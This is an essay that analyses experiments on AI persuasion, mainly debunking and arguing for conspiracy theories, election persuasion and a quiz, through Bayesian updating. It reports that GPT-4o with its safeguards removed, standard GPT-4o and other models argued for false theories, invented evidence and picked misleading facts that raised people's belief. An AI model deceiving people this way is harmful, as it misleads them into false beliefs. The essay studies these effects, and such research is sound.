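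A better defense of the participants is that someone can be calibrated across all her beliefs and still be wrong about most of those a better-informed person picks out. If a researcher selects only the false claims from everything a calibrated person believes at 80 percent, that person will be wrong about all of them. This defense has some force when researchers choose the claims, as Rabb and colleagues did with their six antisemitic theories. It's less convincing for the 2024 experiments, where participants chose their own theories and knew the question was about conspiracy theories. A calibrated person would have considered how seldom such theories turn out to be true and lowered her rating before the AI said anything.

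So the prior probably explains a good part of the fall. People became too sure of the claim before the experiment began, perhaps by reasoning badly or trusting poor sources. That earlier mistake does not show that they updated their beliefs badly in response to the conversation.

### The few true theories

If participants were following the evidence, their belief in a true theory should stay the same or rise, even though the AI had instructions to argue against it. In the example, believers in a true theory become more confident in it by almost five points on average.

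Costello and colleagues analyzed the 1.2 percent of cases where the theory was true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments during the Cold War. Belief rose by 6.51 points on a 100-point scale relative to the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 39.42 points to a rise of 52.45. If the percentage refers to all 2,190 participants in the original article, the subset had about 26 people, split between debunking and control. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether people's beliefs moved toward the truth or whether the AI talked them out of true beliefs as easily as false ones.

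They also report that the effect for true theories differed from the effect for the rest by 20.57 points, with an interval from 8.00 to 33.14. This seems to be much better evidence of truth-tracking, but the interval is narrower than the one for true theories alone, and a difference between two groups is normally at least as uncertain as the less certain group. The narrower interval may come from a statistical model that estimates the variation from the whole sample, assuming that the few people with true theories vary as much as everyone else. The expression of concern that *Science* published in 2026 is another reason for caution. The screening problem that Phelan describes affects who counts as a participant, and adding or removing three or four people could change the result for such a small group.

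The AI may do worse against true theories, because a persuader who mostly sticks to true statements should find it harder to argue against something that happened. Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker, who rated 127 of 128 claims by the AI as true and one as misleading. But these claims came from example conversations across the 11 main topics, so they may reveal little about what the AI told people who had named MK Ultra.

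### Why thousands of participants do not help

Two thousand participants, normally plenty for measuring an average, are not enough to test Bayes plausibility. Its average is taken across cases where the claim is true and cases where it is false, and adding participants does not change whether the claim is true.

If a weather forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow, a thousand residents of the same town can report whether it rained, but together their reports provide only one day of evidence about her forecasts. Judging whether her 80 percent forecasts are well calibrated would require evidence from many days.

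A debunking study of a single theory has the same problem. If 1,000 people with a prior of 0.80 discuss the same false theory and all follow Bayes' rule, their average posterior will be very close to 0.611, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. A researcher who tested this average against the prior would find it about 50 standard errors too low and wrongly reject Bayes plausibility. Recruiting 10,000 more participants would only strengthen the mistaken rejection.

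Testing more claims would help. If claims that people believed with 80 percent confidence were true 80 percent of the time, independently of one another, the believers' average would vary from claim to claim with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 90 claims, however many people discussed each one.

The participants in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* held different theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, but evidence that a lone gunman acted for his own reasons would count against all of them. The later experiment added a second event and, according to New Atlas, brought the total number of participants to 1,514.

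The experiments by Costello and colleagues covered a far wider variety of subjects, because participants named their own theories. The researchers sorted these into 12 common types and found that belief fell significantly in all but one, and that the effect did not differ significantly between types. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to one subject. But the theories varied little in truth, because nearly all of them were false.

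Participants' signals were also related because everyone talked to versions of the same model with the same instructions. If people generally underestimate how well GPT-4 Turbo can argue, that error shifts their ratings in the same direction and does not average out. A large sample gives a very precise estimate of the combined effect of that error and the real evidence, but it does not separate the two.

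### What an observer should expect

Anyone familiar with the research could still have predicted the direction of the shift. But a debunker and a believer expect different signals because their priors differ, and we can use the example to calculate how far apart their predictions are.

An observer who gives the theory a probability of 0.05 weights the two averages by his own prior and expects the believer to end up at

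$$0.05\times 0.847+0.95\times 0.611=0.623.$$

He expects her belief to fall by almost 18 points, while she expects no change. She also expects that if he updates on the same signals, his belief will move toward hers, rising on average from 0.05 to 0.16.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved that if two Bayesians, A and B, have different priors, A expects new evidence to move B's average belief toward A's prior but not past it, and B expects the same of A. Each also expects a more informative source to move the other's average belief further. One source is more informative than another if adding random noise to its signals could reproduce the other's signals. An uninformative source doesn't change B's belief, while A expects a source that always reveals the truth to bring B's average belief exactly to A's prior.

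A single signal can move the two people's beliefs further apart. But each expects their own belief to stay the same on average and the other's to move closer, so both expect to disagree less afterwards. Kartik and colleagues note that, for a claim that is either true or false, their theorem is equivalent to Francetich and Kreps's result. With more than two possibilities, their theorem needs further assumptions about how the priors and signals are ordered, and neither result implies the other.

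If a researcher thinks that participants' theories are probably false and that the AI's arguments are informative, he can therefore predict that debunking will work without assuming that participants reason badly.

### Do people expect this of each other?

In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested whether ordinary people have these expectations. They recruited 603 Americans online and used twelve factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails. Participants estimated the probability that a statement was true, saw a signal that matched the truth either 65 or 90 percent of the time, and then estimated the probability again. They knew how accurate the signal was.

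One group of about 200 did only this. Another group also saw a signal given to an earlier participant and predicted how that participant had responded. A third group predicted the average posterior of a set of earlier participants who had all started with the same prior. They saw that prior and the accuracy of the participants' signals, but not the signals themselves. In every group, accurate answers improved a participant's chance of a $10 bonus.

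When predictors had nearly the same prior as the people whose beliefs they were predicting, they expected almost no change in average belief, as Bayes plausibility requires. The expected change was not statistically distinguishable from zero with the weaker signals and was about five points with the stronger ones.

When the priors differed, predictors expected the others to move toward them, as the theorem implies. But they adjusted too little for the accuracy of the signals. They expected the gap to shrink by about 12 points with the weaker signals and 17 with the stronger ones. For comparison, a Bayesian at 0.20 predicting people at 0.80 should expect them to move about 4 points with the weaker signals and 32 with the stronger ones. Signal accuracy clearly affected predictions mainly when the priors were more than 40 points apart. It had essentially no effect on predictions about three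 politically sensitive statements, such as one about spending on foreign aid.

The main reason is that people expected others to respond weakly to evidence, and they were partly right. Agranov and Detkova modeled how participants updated their own beliefs with an equation that raises the prior odds and the Bayes factor to powers, as Augenblick and Rabin do. For a Bayesian, both powers are 1. The participants' powers were 0.55 for the prior and 0.46 for the evidence, so they gave each roughly half its proper weight. They thought others gave their priors even less weight, with a power of 0.31.

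Under Bayes' rule, a probability of 0 or 1 can never change. But people who had given one of these answers and then saw a contradicting signal ended up, on average, 63 percent confident in their original answer, which suggests they were less certain than they had reported. A rating of 100 in a debunking study may also mean less than full certainty.

These estimates come from short statements and signals of known accuracy, so they may not apply to a conversation. If they did, the believer who starts at 0.80 would move to 0.564 after a strong rebuttal and to 0.840 without one.

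| Average belief after the conversation, from 0.80 | Theory false | Theory true |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.611 | 0.847 |
| Weights estimated by Agranov and Detkova | 0.592 | 0.757 |

With a false theory, people who gave the prior and the evidence about half their proper weight would end up with an average belief within two points of that of perfect Bayesians. With a true theory, the Bayesians' average belief would rise by almost five points, while the other group's would fall by four. The 2024 experiments had only about two dozen people with true theories, and the confidence interval for their average change in belief is more than 90 points wide, so it easily includes both results.

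## What do experiments show in which the AI argues for either side?

Among Bayesians with correct expectations, average belief in a false theory can fall but cannot rise. Several teams have randomly chosen which side an AI argues, in experiments that could reveal such a rise.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reported four online experiments with 3,996 American adults. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. The researchers kept only people who rated the theory strictly between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned half to a debunking conversation and half to a bunking conversation, in which the AI argued that the theory was true. In three of the four experiments,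 the AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers' colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organization, had retrained to remove almost all of its safeguards. The 1,092 participants began with an average belief of 55. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 12.2 to 15.1), and debunking lowered it by 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1). The two effects did not differ significantly in size, but 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7 percent after bunking.

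The safeguards made little difference. In the second experiment, with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o, the model tried to argue for the theory in 97 percent of bunking conversations. Belief rose by 11.9 points in the bunking arm and fell by 12.9 in the debunking arm.

### Averaging over the two arms

If participants considered the AI equally likely to argue for or against their theory, a test of Bayes plausibility should compare the average belief across the two arms with the prior. This average rose by 0.8 points in the first experiment (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.0) and fell by 0.5 points in the second. The combined arms pass the plain martingale test, although each arm looks like a violation on its own.

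However, an automated fact-check by Costello and colleagues rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true. Bayesians with correct expectations should therefore have become less confident in them on average, and we can estimate by how much.

Treat the first group as one person who starts at 0.55, moves to 0.686 if the AI argues for the theory and moves to 0.429 if it argues against. These moves correspond to Bayes factors of 1.79 and 0.61. For her beliefs to satisfy Bayes plausibility, she must think that the AI will argue for the theory with probability 0.59 if it is true and 0.33 if it is false. If she were right about that, her average belief in a false theory would end up at

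$$0.33\times 0.686+0.67\times 0.429\approx 0.51,$$

a fall of almost four points. The observed average did not fall, because the random assignment made the AI argue for false theories half the time and not a third of the time.

The estimate does not account for differences between participants. The experiments also had no control group, so anything that raised ratings by four points in both arms would hide the expected fall. Such a rise seems unlikely, since ratings in the control groups of the 2024 experiments fell slightly.

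Averaging over arms also hides demand effects. If participants moved their ratings toward the AI's side only out of politeness, the rises and falls would cancel and the average would again equal the prior.

### What follows from a random side

A participant who knew that a coin flip had decided the AI's side could learn only from how good its case was, not from which side it took. Bayes plausibility would then apply within each arm separately, and her average belief in a false theory should not rise even when the AI argues for it.

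Suppose she starts at 0.55 and knows that the AI has instructions to argue for the theory. She thinks it will make a strong case with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.6 if it is false. A strong case raises her belief to 0.647, and a weak one lowers it to 0.234, since she expected better from a true theory. If the theory is false and she is right about the AI, her average belief will be

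$$0.6\times 0.647+0.4\times 0.234=0.482.$$

Most people in her position would become more confident, but their average confidence would fall by almost seven points. So Bayesians who knew how the experiment worked could not have produced the 13.6-point rise in the bunking arm.

If the AI argues equally well whether a theory is true or false, the quality of its case is also uninformative, and people's beliefs should not change in either arm. In that case, the fall in belief after debunking was also a mistake, even though it brought people closer to the truth.

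This stronger conclusion needs more assumptions. Participants must be unable to tell true claims from invented ones, either from their own knowledge or from how the AI presents them. Above all, the AI must argue each side about as persuasively when a theory is true as when it is false. The bunking experiments cannot show whether it does, because 2 percent of 3,996 people is only about 80, spread over two arms and several models. A real conspiracy usually leaves documents and witnesses that an AI can cite, which should help it argue for a true theory, though this advantage matters less if the AI is free to invent them.

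### Did participants think the AI was impartial?

Participants may not have known that the AI had an assigned side. Someone who thinks the AI is impartial and well informed has good reason to become more confident in a theory it supports. If she expects the AI to support 90 percent of true theories and 10 percent of false ones, its support has a Bayes factor of 9 and should raise her belief from 0.55 to 0.92. The average after bunking was about 0.69, so participants were cautious by that standard. Their mistake would be in what they expected of the AI rather than in how they applied Bayes' rule.

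This explanation is consistent with what the researchers told participants. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent statement warned that information in the study might not be accurate. But those in the bunking arm learned only after the conversation that the AI had probably given them false claims. Before that, they rated its bias close to the middle of a five-point scale, as did the debunking group. They would probably have rated it as more biased if they had recognized it as an advocate with an assigned position. Trust in AI even rose after both kinds of conversation, and rose more after bunking.

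People's response to correction also fits the idea that they had trusted the AI too much. After the written warning, a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the bunking conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behavior rose from 49 to 99 after bunking, then fell to 10 after the correction.

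A Bayesian who learns that a seemingly impartial source was playing a part should discard most of what she inferred from its support. The rebuttals give her reason to lower her belief further. But participants who had debunking conversations fell by 12.1 points from the same starting level, about twice as far as those who were corrected after bunking. Some of bunking's effect may have survived the correction. The correction may also have been weaker than a full debunking because it addressed particular false claims rather than the whole theory.

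### When the model keeps to the facts

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In bunking conversations, the share of its supporting claims that were false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. Bunking now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0.

The reduction came partly from the 14.8 percent of conversations in the bunking arm in which the model did not argue for the theory. The model often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But bunking was also weaker when the model complied, producing 64 percent of the effect it had under the standard instructions.

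The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four newer models. The instructions again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Change after bunking | Change after debunking | Average over arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | −3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | +3.1 |
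| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | −4.6 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | +1.2 |

GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations where it was told to argue for it. Average belief in the bunking arm fell by 14.0 points.

If GPT-5.2 would have complied more readily with a request to argue for a true theory, then the side it took was evidence, and participants were right to update on it. The same may hold, to a lesser degree, for GPT-4o under the accuracy instruction, where average belief across the arms fell by about three points, as it should for false claims. The average rose by about three points with Claude Opus 4.6, which is the wrong direction for Bayesians with correct expectations. That rise is only just distinguishable from zero and is one of several results, so it may be chance.

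Accurate claims can still mislead. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of the information in the bunking conversations was accurate. Belief rose by 5.1 points even in the truth-constrained bunking conversations that scored in the top quarter for accuracy. The model had chosen suggestive facts and left out their context.

The fourth experiment makes it less clear what the higher ratings after bunking meant. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Bunking raised it by less than nine points with both Claude and Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. The researchers argue that politeness toward the experimenters should have affected posts as much as ratings, so they doubt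 that it explains the results. But people may have raised their ratings without being convinced enough to support the theory publicly.

### Arguing for opposing candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), an AI argued for one of two rival candidates before elections in three countries. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after a short conversation with the AI. In some of the Canadian and Polish conversations, the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence.

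| Election | Participants | Gap between arms | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 (Harris or Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 (Carney or Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 (Trzaskowski or Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

The gap is the difference in final preference between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other, adjusted for their initial ratings. It therefore combines the shifts in both directions.

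Intended votes also shifted toward whichever candidate the AI argued for. In the United States, the share of people who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after the pro-Harris conversation, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after the pro-Trump one. In Canada, support for Carney rose by 5.0 points, and support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when the AI could use facts.

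The AI mainly changed the preferences of people who disagreed with it at the start. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* likewise reports that voters in all three countries moved toward the candidate they had liked less. In the American experiment, people who already agreed with the AI raised their stated chance of voting, by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 points among Harris supporters.

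The largest shifts concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who heard the case for it ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case against. Support among strong opponents rose by 14.8 points relative to a control group, while support among strong supporters fell by 5.6. One possible reason for the larger shifts is that people had thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. Someone who gives a rating of 50 may have weighed a lot of evidence on both sides or seen hardly any, and a Bayesian who has seen little evidence should change her rating more when she hears new evidence.

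AI supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than AI supporting their opponents, according to a summary of Lin and colleagues by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the model has instructions to be truthful. Inaccuracy did not consistently make an argument less persuasive. In Canada the AI moved more intended votes to the right-wing candidate than to his opponent, but in the United States it moved fewer.

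Sources disagree about whether participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia states that they did. But according to the supplement by Lin and colleagues, the researchers in the American experiment described the AI as neutral and non-judgmental and said that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They explained only at the end that the AI had instructions to persuade. The supplement describes the American procedure step by step, so it is the better guide, at least for that experiment. "Neutral" may have been meant to reassure participants that the AI would not judge their opinions, but they could easily have taken it to mean that the AI had no preferred candidate.

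### When does the rule apply to support for a candidate?

A preference for a candidate is not true or false, so it can't drift toward the truth as belief in a factual claim does. Bayes plausibility can still apply if the rating is an expected value. Write $X$ for some quantity the voter cares about, such as how much better off she would be under one candidate than under the other. If her rating is her expectation of $X$, then

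$$\sum_s q(s)\,E[X\mid s]=E[X],$$

where $q(s)$ is again how often she expects each signal. Her average rating after the conversation must equal her rating before it, as with a probability.

But a rating may also reflect party identity or a passing mood. If a friendly chat leaves her warmer toward a candidate, her rating can rise predictably without breaking any rule, because the rating isn't a forecast. Vote choice doesn't have to average to its starting value either, because it depends on a threshold, as the judge's verdict did. Her stated chance of voting is a probability, but encouragement can change whether she votes as well as what she knows about it. Lin and colleagues' scale ran from strong support for one candidate to strong support for the other, which doesn't show what participants meant by their ratings.

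Even if ratings are expected values, an AI that tells only the truth can move them in opposite directions. Suppose a voter rates a candidate by the percentage of ten policy positions on which they agree. She knows none of the candidate's positions and thinks agreement on each is as likely as disagreement, so her rating starts at 50. An AI that supports the candidate then tells her about three positions, and she agrees with all of them.

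If she thinks the AI chose the three positions at random, she should expect to agree with half of the remaining seven, for a total of 6.5, and raise her rating to 65. If she knows that the AI looked for positions she would like, she learns only that she agrees with at least three of the ten. That was already 95 percent likely, so her rating should rise only to about 52. An AI that opposes the candidate could similarly lower her rating to 35 if she thinks it chose at random, or to 48 if she knows it looked for positions she would dislike.

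If an experiment assigned half of such voters to each side, their average rating would stay at 50 whether they moved two points or, because they mistook the AI for a neutral source, 15 points. The effect of withholding facts also fits both possibilities, because facts would persuade people who overlook that the AI selected them and, to a lesser extent, people who allow for it.

### A quiz with known answers

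Questions with known answers let researchers compare persuasion toward the truth with persuasion away from it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. The questions covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

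| Persuader | Correct, argued for right answer | Correct, argued for wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

People who worked alone got 70.2 percent right. Claude therefore raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The two effects are almost the same size when measured in odds, since Claude multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.99 in the first case and divided them by 1.92 in the second.

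This is some support for the assumption, which the bunking experiments could not test, that an AI is about as persuasive for true claims as for false ones. The support is indirect, because illusions and trivia questions are very different from conspiracy theories. Politeness is also a less likely explanation here than in the other experiments, because quiz takers lost money if they gave an answer they thought was wrong.

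The researchers told quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", and did not present it as impartial. Quiz takers still responded as if Claude argued for the right answer about two-thirds of the time, when it did so only half the time. A Bayesian who knew the true rate should have ignored the arguments if they could not check any of them. If they could check some, they should have done better with the persuader than alone, because they could disregard advice that wasn't worth following. On average, neither Claude nor the human persuaders improved quiz takers' accuracy.

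In a follow-up experiment with the model DeepSeek v3, quiz takers' accuracy was 75.3 percent when they worked alone, 83.6 percent when the model argued for the right answer, and 57.8 percent when it argued for the wrong one. The last two figures average 70.7 percent, so quiz takers would have done better on average without the model.

Some quiz takers seem to have noticed that they were trusting the AI too much. Over the ten questions, they became less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their acceptance of its right answers did not fall significantly. Liu and colleagues also found that people who had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude less often afterwards, with the rate falling from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. There was no such drop when the persuader was human.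 This suggests that people began with mistaken expectations about the AI and revised them, as a Bayesian would, although the analysis was exploratory and ten questions were too few to correct those expectations fully.

Quiz takers may also have updated their beliefs in non-Bayesian ways. Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. If an AI sounds equally certain when it is wrong, its tone is no reason to believe it. Liu and colleagues treat the finding about these words with caution because they only counted the words and did not vary them experimentally.

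The human persuaders are the clearest example of how an average can hide persuasion. Quiz takers whom they tried to persuade got 70.2 percent of questions right, the same as people who worked alone, because the persuaders raised accuracy by almost eight points on half of the questions and lowered it by almost eight on the other half.

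## Do the shifts come from the information in the dialogue?

Perhaps people shift because they hear many relevant facts they did not know. An AI can make dozens of claims in ten minutes, and even if each is weak evidence, together they could justify a large change of belief.

Suppose that a believer goes from 0.80 to 0.60 after a conversation in which the AI makes twenty claims. Her odds fall from 4 to 1.5, a Bayes factor of 0.375. If the claims are independent pieces of evidence, their Bayes factors multiply, so each claim needs a factor of only

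$$0.375^{1/20}\approx 0.952.$$

In other words, she has to think she was about 5 percent less likely to hear each claim if the theory is true than if it is false. Most facts that bear on a theory at all would meet that standard, so a 20-point drop after twenty good claims isn't a sign of gullibility.

### When twenty claims are worth fewer

Claims are independent in this sense if, once she knows whether the theory is true, hearing one claim does not change how likely she is to hear the next. Real arguments rarely work like that. The general rule for claims $c_1,\dots,c_n$ is

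$$\frac{P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid\text{true})}{P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid\text{false})}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(c_i\mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1},\text{true})}{P(c_i\mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1},\text{false})},$$

so each claim counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones. If the AI cites an official investigation and then three newspapers that relied on it, the newspapers add almost nothing. If the twenty claims merely restate five independent facts, the Bayes factor is 0.952 to the fifth power, or 0.78, and a careful listener should end up at 0.76.

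Selection also reduces the weight of the claims, as it did for the voter who heard only about policies she would like. Suppose the believer thinks that 50 percent of the relevant facts count against the theory if it is false, and 47.6 percent if it is true. If the AI picked twenty facts at random and all of them counted against the theory, each would have a Bayes factor of 0.952. But suppose the AI searched 40 facts for twenty that helped its case. It would have a 56 percent chance of finding enough if the theory is false and 44 percent if it is true, so the twenty together would have a Bayes factor of only 0.79. With 100 facts to search, it would be almost certain to find twenty whether or not the theory is true.

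| What the listener thinks of the twenty claims | Bayes factor | Belief, starting from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and picked at random | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Restatements of five independent facts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Picked from 40 facts to make a case | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Picked from 100 facts to make a case | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A language model instructed to persuade can draw on an enormous supply of facts that support its side, so someone who knows this should learn little from how many it lists. A single fact can still be strong evidence against a theory if it would be very unlikely if the theory were true, no matter how the model found it.

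### What makes an AI more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested which features of an AI make it more persuasive. Across three experiments, 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The model argued for the position regardless of the participant's view. The 707 positions covered subjects from housing to national security and were balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning.

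The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Agreement with a policy is not a probability, so the results cannot test Bayes plausibility directly, but they can show what makes a shift larger.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
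| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| Small and large open models with a reward model | 2.3 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

For comparison, a model with no instruction except to be as persuasive as possible shifted agreement by 8.3 points.

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the adjustments a developer makes after a model's initial training. The reward model was a second AI that had learned which replies changed people's minds in earlier conversations. At each turn, it chose the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies. Larger models were generally more persuasive, but the researchers found no reliable gain from size among models that companies such as OpenAI had post-trained in their own ways.

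They also randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. Instructing the AI to supply facts was the most persuasive. Human campaigners have had success with appealing to listeners' moral values and with drawing out their views before arguing, but both strategies were less persuasive here than simply instructing the AI to persuade. Withholding facts also made the AI much less persuasive in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues.

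The small effect of personalization is a little surprising if information is what matters, since an AI that knows why someone holds a view can pick the facts most relevant to her. In one version, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial rating and her written explanation of it. But participants in the other conversations could also explain their views as they talked, and the model could adapt its replies. The comparison therefore shows that knowing someone's views in advance adds little, but it doesn't test whether the AI could have persuaded people equally well without responding to what they said.

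### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. In a sample of messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87).

The strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasion across combinations of model, training and instructions, and for 75 percent among models that companies had post-trained. These percentages describe differences between versions of the AI, not how much of any person's change of opinion was caused by information.

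The researchers randomly assigned the models, strategies and training methods, so their comparisons show that telling an AI to supply facts makes it more persuasive. They did not randomly assign the number of claims. An instruction to supply facts may also change a reply's length, tone and how expert it sounds, any of which could affect the listener. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is also very uncertain because it is based on only eight strategies. The estimate is 0.77, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

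The number of claims does not seem to fully explain the reward model's effect on persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models and made them 2.3 points more persuasive. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of those points. The reward model may also have chosen better claims or better ways of presenting them.

### Slowing the AI down

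A later set of experiments came closer to changing the amount of information directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about ten British policy proposals. The AI shifted agreement by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had helped choose the issues, had researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

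In another experiment, the AI raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with those who had an unrelated chat, participants gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. People seem less likely to give away money out of politeness than to move a slider, though a donation is not a belief.

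The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. So the researchers made a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per reply and waited as long as a debater before sending each one. This version made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI, and its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller. It was no more persuasive than debaters who had returned after coaching.

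Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion. Persuasion was more strongly related to the number of claims than to the number of words. In the quiz experiment with Claude, words of extreme certainty had seemed to help explain the AI's advantage, but here the AI used fewer of them than the human persuaders did.

This is better evidence than the earlier correlation because the researchers randomly assigned people to the restricted or unrestricted AI. But they restricted length and speed together, and the number of claims fell as a result. Participants who talked to the restricted AI gave ratings about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and how much they learned, and 6 to 7 points lower for how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation. The researchers note that long, instant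 replies may also give people less opportunity to think of objections. If so, the unrestricted AI was more persuasive partly because people examined its claims less carefully.

The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the results for the coached debaters, who had practiced against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. Coaching raised their number of claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54 percent, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet they matched the restricted AI, which made more than twice as many claims. If the number of claims were all that mattered, the restricted AI should have beaten them by three or four points. The debaters may have chosen stronger claims, or persuaded people in ways that don't depend on claims.

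### Debunking with and without evidence

*Just the facts* examined the same question for conspiracy theories, using eight versions of a debunking dialogue that differed in what the AI did and what participants knew about it. The effect held up when researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and when they asked participants to debate it. It also held up when the AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when its explanations were concise. It disappeared when the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

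The version without counterevidence is the best sign that debunking depends on evidence, or at least on something that looks like evidence, because an eloquent AI that disagreed at length was not enough. The short explanations in the concise version did not do badly, which suggests that people were not simply responding to the volume of text.

The overwhelming majority of participants who felt persuaded credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, so these explanations are weak support on their own. But when the researchers analyzed the AI's tactics, only those based on reasoning significantly accounted for the change in belief. Participants who more habitually look for evidence against their own views also changed more, as expected if they were responding to evidence.

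The effect among people who knew that the AI was meant to change their minds is harder to interpret. Someone who learns that she is dealing with an advocate should give less weight to the facts it selects. Perhaps the other participants had already guessed the AI's purpose, so people learned nothing new from the announcement. Or perhaps people know that an advocate selects its facts but do not adjust for this.

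### What happens when the facts are wrong?

If people learn from the claims in a dialogue, it should matter whether those claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments, and found 81 percent more accurate than not. The model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

Several changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, agreement rose by 15.9 points, compared with an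 average of 9.4 points for all conversations, and 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

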